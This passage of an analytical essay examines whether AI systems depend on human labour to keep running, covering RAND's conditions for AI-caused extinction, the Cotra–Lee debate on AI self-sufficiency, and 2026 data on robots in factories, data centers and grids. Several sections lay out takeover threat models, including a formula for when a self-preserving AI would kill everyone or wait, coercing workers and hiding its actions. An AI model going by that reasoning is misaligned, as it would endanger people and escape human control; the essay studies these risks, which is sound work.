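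The robots' skill is harder to judge. Byrnes notes that students have built remotely controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even without fingers. Those demonstrations show what a robot can do while people are available to fix it. In another discussion of the same idea, a skeptic suspected that each robot built from scrap would be less reliable and less precise than the one that built it, and that the original would wear out in the process.

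A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each robot builds new ones at an average rate *b* and breaks beyond repair at an average rate *d*. If *b* is no higher than *d*, any population eventually dies out. If *b* is higher, the chance that a group of *n* robots dies out is

(d/b)ⁿ.

If robots build new robots 50% faster than they break, a group of two has a 44% chance of dying out and a group of ten has about a 2% chance. A larger starting group therefore protects well against bad luck, but it doesn't help for long if the robots can't replace themselves. If 10,000 robots each lasted a year on average and built no others, the last would break after about ten years. Jurkovic's doubts make sense if robots break faster than they build replacements, and Branwen's confidence makes sense if they build faster than they break. Nobody has measured either rate for robots working without human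 help.

### Independence as a condition for extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a different approach to the same issue. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the work a wargame with three simulations. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes a more modest exercise in which a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician analyzed how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change. They considered whether an AI could cause extinction in these ways, but not whether it would try.

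They concluded that an AI could not cause extinction without all four of the following:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Vermeer argues that the last condition is necessary because society would start to collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to keep acting after that. He notes that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. At that death rate, the United States would have about four plant operators and dispatchers left, and about 13 line workers. The grid would fail while hundreds of thousands of people were still alive elsewhere, and an AI that relied on it could do nothing further to them.

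An AI's dependence on the people who run its hardware therefore protects humanity as a species more than it protects any particular person. The killing might stop when the servers failed, but most people could be dead by then.

In a published reply, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objected that RAND had tried to predict what something much smarter than its researchers would do, and had given no reason why an AI would keep to three kinds of threat. It also argued that whoever takes power rarely needs to kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. An AI that gained control in this way could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with people.

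The Dutch comparison is weak because the German army was already fighting in the country, so the bombing was only part of the force the Dutch faced. A reader also complained that the reply had changed the subject, since RAND had chosen to study extinction, not loss of control. But if an AI could rule people without killing them, their labor would keep its power on, and the fourth condition would not stop it from taking control. The condition would only delay extinction until the AI no longer needed that labor.

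### Whether people would keep the machines running

The anonymous essay *one does not simply replace the humans* argues that an AI with almost any goal would do better to keep people around, because they tend to provide physical infrastructure. To replace them, it would have to take over every stage from mining silicon to assembling finished machines. Even an AI that wanted to kill everyone would need a long time to take over that work if it also wanted to survive.

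An AI could take over those jobs much more easily if it did so gradually. Mining companies in southern Africa coped with HIV partly because experienced workers were still alive to train replacements. An AI that learned from living technicians would have the same advantage. If everyone died at once, it would have only what people had written down and what it had already learned.

The number of people an AI needs also affects how easily it could get their help. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She worries about a future in which they need only hundreds or thousands, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might then be enough. Lee thinks AI could in theory direct a society of workers through cameras and earpieces, but he doubts people would put up with it.

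The occupied nuclear sites in Ukraine provide some evidence about whether workers can be coerced into running infrastructure. Staff at Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia kept working under Russian control at first, but most of Zaporizhzhia's Ukrainian-licensed operators eventually left or refused Russian contracts. Russia had soldiers on site and could send replacements. An AI without robots would need people to guard the workers as well as people to do the work.

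Survivors of a disaster might keep a dam running without being coerced, since they would want electricity themselves. They would have less reason to share it with a data center, and people who knew or suspected that an AI had caused the deaths would presumably switch its computers off.

### Whether dependence deters an AI or delays it

An AI that depends on people has a reason not to kill them, but the strength of that reason depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Let *s* be its own estimate of its chance of surviving if it kills everyone now, and *w* its estimate if it first becomes self-sufficient. Let *r* be the chance, in its view, that people shut it down or retrain it before then. If it cares only about surviving to pursue its goals, waiting is better when

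(1 − r) × w > s.

If *s* is 10% and *w* is 90%, the AI should wait unless it thinks people are at least 89% likely to stop it. Its dependence on people is a strong restraint in this case, even though waiting is also risky.

As companies automate power plants, repairs and chip factories, *s* goes up. When *s* is 60%, the AI should act if it sees more than a 33% chance that people will stop it. Branwen made this point less formally, writing that every step toward automation and decentralized power weakens the claim that killing everyone would be suicide. On this reasoning, an AI's dependence on people delays the point at which it would act, and the delay is shorter if people work to remove that dependence.

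The AI's estimates could also be wrong. If it had a 10% chance of survival but believed the figure was 60%, it would behave as though it were nearly independent. Such a mistake is easy to imagine, because much of what keeps a grid or a fab running isn't written in any manual. Jurkovic did not expect an AI to make this mistake, but a reader of the AI Impacts article worried about systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe but not to foresee how it would affect them. The reader imagined one that later tried to arrange maintenance and found nobody left to call.

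Other AI systems might help prevent this. One participant in a related discussion expected AIs to monitor each other and be rewarded for exposing plots. Systems that relied on the same grid would also have their own reason to report a plan that would shut them all down, provided they recognized the danger and did not support the plan.

An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, and that an AI without them would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. But some long-term goals do not require survival. A participant in the discussion with Jurkovic gave the example of an AI with a badly written instruction to minimize future human-caused global warming. If everyone died, human emissions would stop for good, even if the AI then stopped running.

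AI Impacts compares an AI that kills the people it depends on to a person who commits murder-suicide, and considers this a lesser worry than an AI that kills to increase its power. It may well be less likely, but the people would still die even if the AI's servers failed three days later.

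## What would have to be automated for computing to run without people

An AI that killed everyone would cause its own shutdown only if people were still doing work that its machines could not. That work includes operating, repairing and eventually replacing the equipment. On an ordinary day, software already does much of the operating, and machines carry wafers through a chip factory without help, but repairs still depend almost entirely on people.

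### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra, the METR researcher who debated Lee, defined a milestone for the end of this dependence. An AI population is self-sufficient if, with its chips, factories, power plants and robots, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She thinks AI might reach this milestone within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

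To stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power equipment and buildings. To grow, they could at first compress their software to fit more copies on the same chips, but later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, make chips and build new power plants. A data center that ran beside a dam for ten years on old chips would therefore not be self-sufficient.

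The definition covers what companies have installed as well as what AI can do. An AI that knew how to run a power plant would not meet it if people still ran all the plants and the AI had no robots there. Cotra doubts that such a gap between ability and deployment would last more than a couple of years, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt technology. That is true of AI companies, but the operators of grids and nuclear plants are much more cautious.

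Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, made an earlier and far more pessimistic estimate. He listed 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself and concluded that complete independence could take more than a century, although human help could speed it up considerably. He rated their difficulty by asking language models, so the estimate deserves little weight. He also noted that people might delay AI's independence to keep their bargaining power, at the risk of making relations with AI more hostile.

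### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra later described stages of automation in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. They compare what a sector would lose without its people and without its AIs:

- adequacy: machines alone can produce something, however little, so removing the people costs less than 100% of output
- parity: removing the AIs slows the sector more than removing the people
- supremacy: output would rise if the people left

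Modern farming has not reached even adequacy by this measure. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people. The losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Chess computers, by contrast, have reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow them down.

Cotra expects AI research to pass these stages before AI production, which includes the fabs, their equipment makers, the power plants and everything else that AI runs on. She thinks AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if people stopped doing AI research today. But she expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it already had. Parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Adequacy might pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research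 to AIs that could barely do it.

Research is easier to automate because nearly all of it happens on computers, where a new copy of an AI can start work at once. AI systems can now often complete very large programming tasks if the results are easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as an increasingly integral part of research at leading AI companies.

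Cotra thinks AIs developed through automated research could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. According to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, she expects AI to outperform the best experts at all remote computer work by the early 2030s, and physical automation could follow within a year or two.

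Even an AI that did research better than any person would depend on people to keep the power grid running until that work was automated. Without electricity, the AI and its experiments would stop.

Adequacy in production comes close to self-sufficiency, but the AIs would also have to replace chips as fast as the chips wore out. If a share *d* of chips fails each year and fabs make *P* new ones, the number of working chips settles at *P*/*d*. At the 9% failure rate used earlier, keeping 100 million chips running would take 9 million new ones a year. Fabs that made 1 million a year could support only about 11 million.

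### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee, the journalist, thinks self-sufficiency is much further off. In his 2026 debate with Cotra, he gave a median estimate of 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does. They disagree partly about how quickly robots will improve and partly about how much of the work robots would have to do.

Lee bases his forecast largely on his reporting about earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They were simple boxes on wheels and worked well, but they are still not everywhere, though the company behind them has grown a lot. He thinks that no humanoid prototype yet has all the necessary abilities, and that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from such a prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

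One reason is the human hand, which can pick up a fragile object without crushing it because it has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, described an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so nobody can collect the data to train them. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lasers to their cameras. Cotra thinks the larger problem is the robots' software, in which case better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

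Hardware companies are working on giving robots a sense of touch. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, says its newest robot hand is the first with touch sensors over its whole surface. AgiLink has made more than 15,000 hands across all its models. If the new hand works as the company claims, it weakens the argument about missing sensors, but a robot would still have to learn to use the sensor data.

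Lee worries as much about durability. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be worth buying. A short working life would also limit how many robots an AI without people could have. If factories made 500,000 robots a year and each lasted five years, 2.5 million would be working at any time. If each lasted six months, only 250,000 would be, and they would also have to keep the robot factories running.

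They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Cotra expects companies to train AI on it because automating the work would be profitable. Lee wondered how profitable, since a fab has already automated most routine tasks and might run no faster without people. Cotra replied that TSMC cannot keep up with the demand for AI chips, so the profit would come from opening more fabs. But companies may have little incentive to automate production of the thousands of less profitable products that fabs and power plants also need. For those, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn a new job without special training.

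Many of the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. Lee mentions miners, loggers, and technicians who climb poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but a person would still have to be there to do the rest. Even if each site needed only one person at a time, covering it around the clock would take just over four people. At that rate, 5,000 people could cover about 1,200 sites, and 100,000 sites would take 420,000 people.

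This is why Cotra and Lee give such different numbers for a heavily automated future. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, though he isn't sure whether the number would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions. For a less automated society in which AI directed people through earpieces, he guesses tens of millions, the same as Cotra's figure for today.

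Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and keep a person for the rest. This would save a lot of labor but wouldn't make a site last much longer without people. If a site had 20 faults a day and robots could fix 99% of them, a fault they couldn't fix would occur every five days on average. If they could fix 99.99%, one would occur every 500 days. Spare equipment would keep the site running through some of these faults, but not indefinitely. Lee points out that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

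Cotra sees another possible path without humanoid robots, in which very capable AI might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that this could eventually work but thinks it might take decades to develop. The evidence from 2026 bears only on the robot path, because no one could learn much from sales figures or factory trials about how close the biological path was.

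### What humanoid robots were doing in 2026

Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that they shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter.

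Most of these robots do not make or repair anything. In the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, about 19% to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Manufacturing and warehouses together received about 4,000 robots. Samsung's chip division alone employs almost 20 times as many people. A Counterpoint analyst said factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year.

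Other market researchers count differently. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global's estimate of about 19,100 robots in the first half of the year, more than 70% of them in industrial and commercial use. "Commercial" may include the shops, tours and shows that Counterpoint lists separately, which would explain much of the difference. IDC (2026) reported in April that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

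Some humanoid robots already work in factories. Eight AgiBot robots load, unload and move parts with millimeter accuracy, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). AgiBot also plans to sell robots for chip packaging and testing, where a lack of staff stopped production during COVID-19. Robots that load the machines would reduce that dependence on staff, but engineers would still have to repair the machines.

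IDC and Smart Analytics Global expect about half a million humanoid robots to ship each year by 2030. Reaching that from Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000 for 2026 would take growth of nearly 80% a year. If that growth continued, total shipments would pass ten million in 2034, within Cotra's ten years. Lee said that a rapid rise in robot numbers would be a sign he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. But shipments don't measure how many robots still work. AgiBot said in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a prototype and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

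### Robots in data centers

Meta has gone beyond inspection and is testing robots on repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, describes two-armed robots that have practiced swapping network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Another robot arm switches servers off and on. At a site in Ohio, machines pull out components and push them back in, which often fixes a bad connection.

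The cable robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. A Meta worker said a successful system could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines AI companies most want. Even its simpler inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras cannot tell a green light from a red one. People have to carry some of these robots between buildings. The head of another robotics company told WIRED that the field had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

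Microsoft has tested a pair of robot arms that plug in transceivers, the parts that connect servers to optical cables. One arm moves tangled cables out of the way, and the other inserts the transceiver. The pair completed the task in experiments. A working data center would also need robots that could find the fault, fetch the right part and test the connection afterward.

Some data centers have bought robot dogs. Jacobs, in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, describes a site in Utah where the robots look for overheating equipment and alert technicians. The equipment would keep overheating if no technician responded.

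### Robots on the grid

China has the most ambitious published plans for grid robots. Lin Chunting (2026) reported in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* that State Grid, the country's largest power company, planned to buy 8,500 robots in 2026 for about 6.8 billion yuan. It wanted 5,000 four-legged robots, 3,000 two-armed inspection robots and 500 humanoids. Only the humanoids, 6% of the total, were specifically for work on live lines.

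Inspection is being automated fastest. China Southern Power Grid says robots have replaced more than 80% of repetitive manual inspections at one of its Guangzhou branches. A new robot can check a string of 35 insulators on a 500-kilovolt line in six minutes with more than 95% accuracy, according to Global Times' *China develops intelligent diagnostic robot for insulators on electricity transmission lines*. A short-staffed utility could use such robots to send its few crews where they are most needed, but someone still has to climb the tower to replace a faulty insulator.

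Some robots already work on live power lines, which makes the work safer, but they still need human crews. In Heilongjiang province, two-armed robots connect new 10-kilovolt lines, replace surge arresters and trim branches, according to *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В* (2026). Branches would increasingly endanger the lines of an abandoned grid, but electricians on the ground control these robots with tablets. State Grid Ningdong Power Supply Company's *State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance* (2026) describes a robot that fitted devices to keep birds off two poles. The robot did the fitting itself, but the job also took a bucket truck, a ground crew and remote operators.

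Lin's later article *机器人投入电力现场：三道关卡待跨越* (2026) reports that people in the industry expect large-scale use of grid robots to take several more years. Liang Shouyu, an AI specialist at China Southern Power Grid, named three obstacles: reliability near high voltage, tasks with many steps, and delicate work such as touching a probe to a small contact. In a competition for grid robots, many teams failed at opening and operating an equipment cabinet because their robots could not plan and correct a long series of actions.

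Liang also explained that remote control is only a temporary solution. A robot at an isolated substation has to recharge itself, avoid obstacles and get up after a fall, and a company with thousands of robots cannot keep a person ready to rescue each one. A power company would therefore need robots nearly as independent as those an AI would need without people.

An AI could use software to operate the dams, wind farms and solar plants that people already run remotely. It would still need something to replace the crews who drive out to fix failed bearings, pumps and inverters.

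### Signs that dependence is falling

The time a site runs before a person has to do something, including by remote control, is a better measure of AI's dependence on people than robot sales or job losses. A company could cut 95% of its technicians and still be unable to run for a week without the rest. The table lists five possible signs and the nearest existing evidence for each.

| Sign | What to measure | Nearest evidence |
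|---|---|---|
| Unattended operation | Days until a data center or power plant needs a person | Microsoft's undersea servers, which had power and monitoring from land |
| Robot-only repair | Share of faults that robots find, fix and test without remote help | Meta's supervised trials |
| A fab without engineers | Days of normal output and yield with nobody in the building | Samsung's claim that protecting its wafers and machines takes 7,000 people |
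| Robots that maintain robots | Average working life, and the share of repairs that other robots do | Shipment counts, which omit breakdowns |
| Total dependence | The fewest people who could keep AI systems running | Cotra's guess of tens of millions |

Unattended tests would have to be long to be convincing. If faults that need a person occur at random, *T* days without such a fault at one site would show, with 95% confidence, only that these faults occur at least *T*/3 days apart on average. A 90-day run would therefore establish an average gap of at least 30 days, while 90-day runs at ten similar sites would establish at least 300 days if none of the sites had such a fault. The tests would also need to include storms and equipment failures, since a test during a quiet spring would provide little evidence about how the sites would run in winter.

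Market researchers such as Counterpoint and IDC track robot shipments, and in its 2026 survey Uptime Institute asked data center operators what they would trust AI to control. These figures cover parts of the problem, but Cotra wants a map of the whole system that shows what people and robots do at each stage, how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and how that number changes over time. In the debate she described this as a project somebody could do, which suggests she did not know of a finished one.

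Companies could supply some of the data from their maintenance records. A data center operator could log each time a person touched a machine or overrode its software, and whether a robot could have done the job. The operator could also run a drill in which the staff stayed outside for a weekend and went in only if something was about to break. The same drill would cost a fab much more, since one fault could ruin thousands of wafers.
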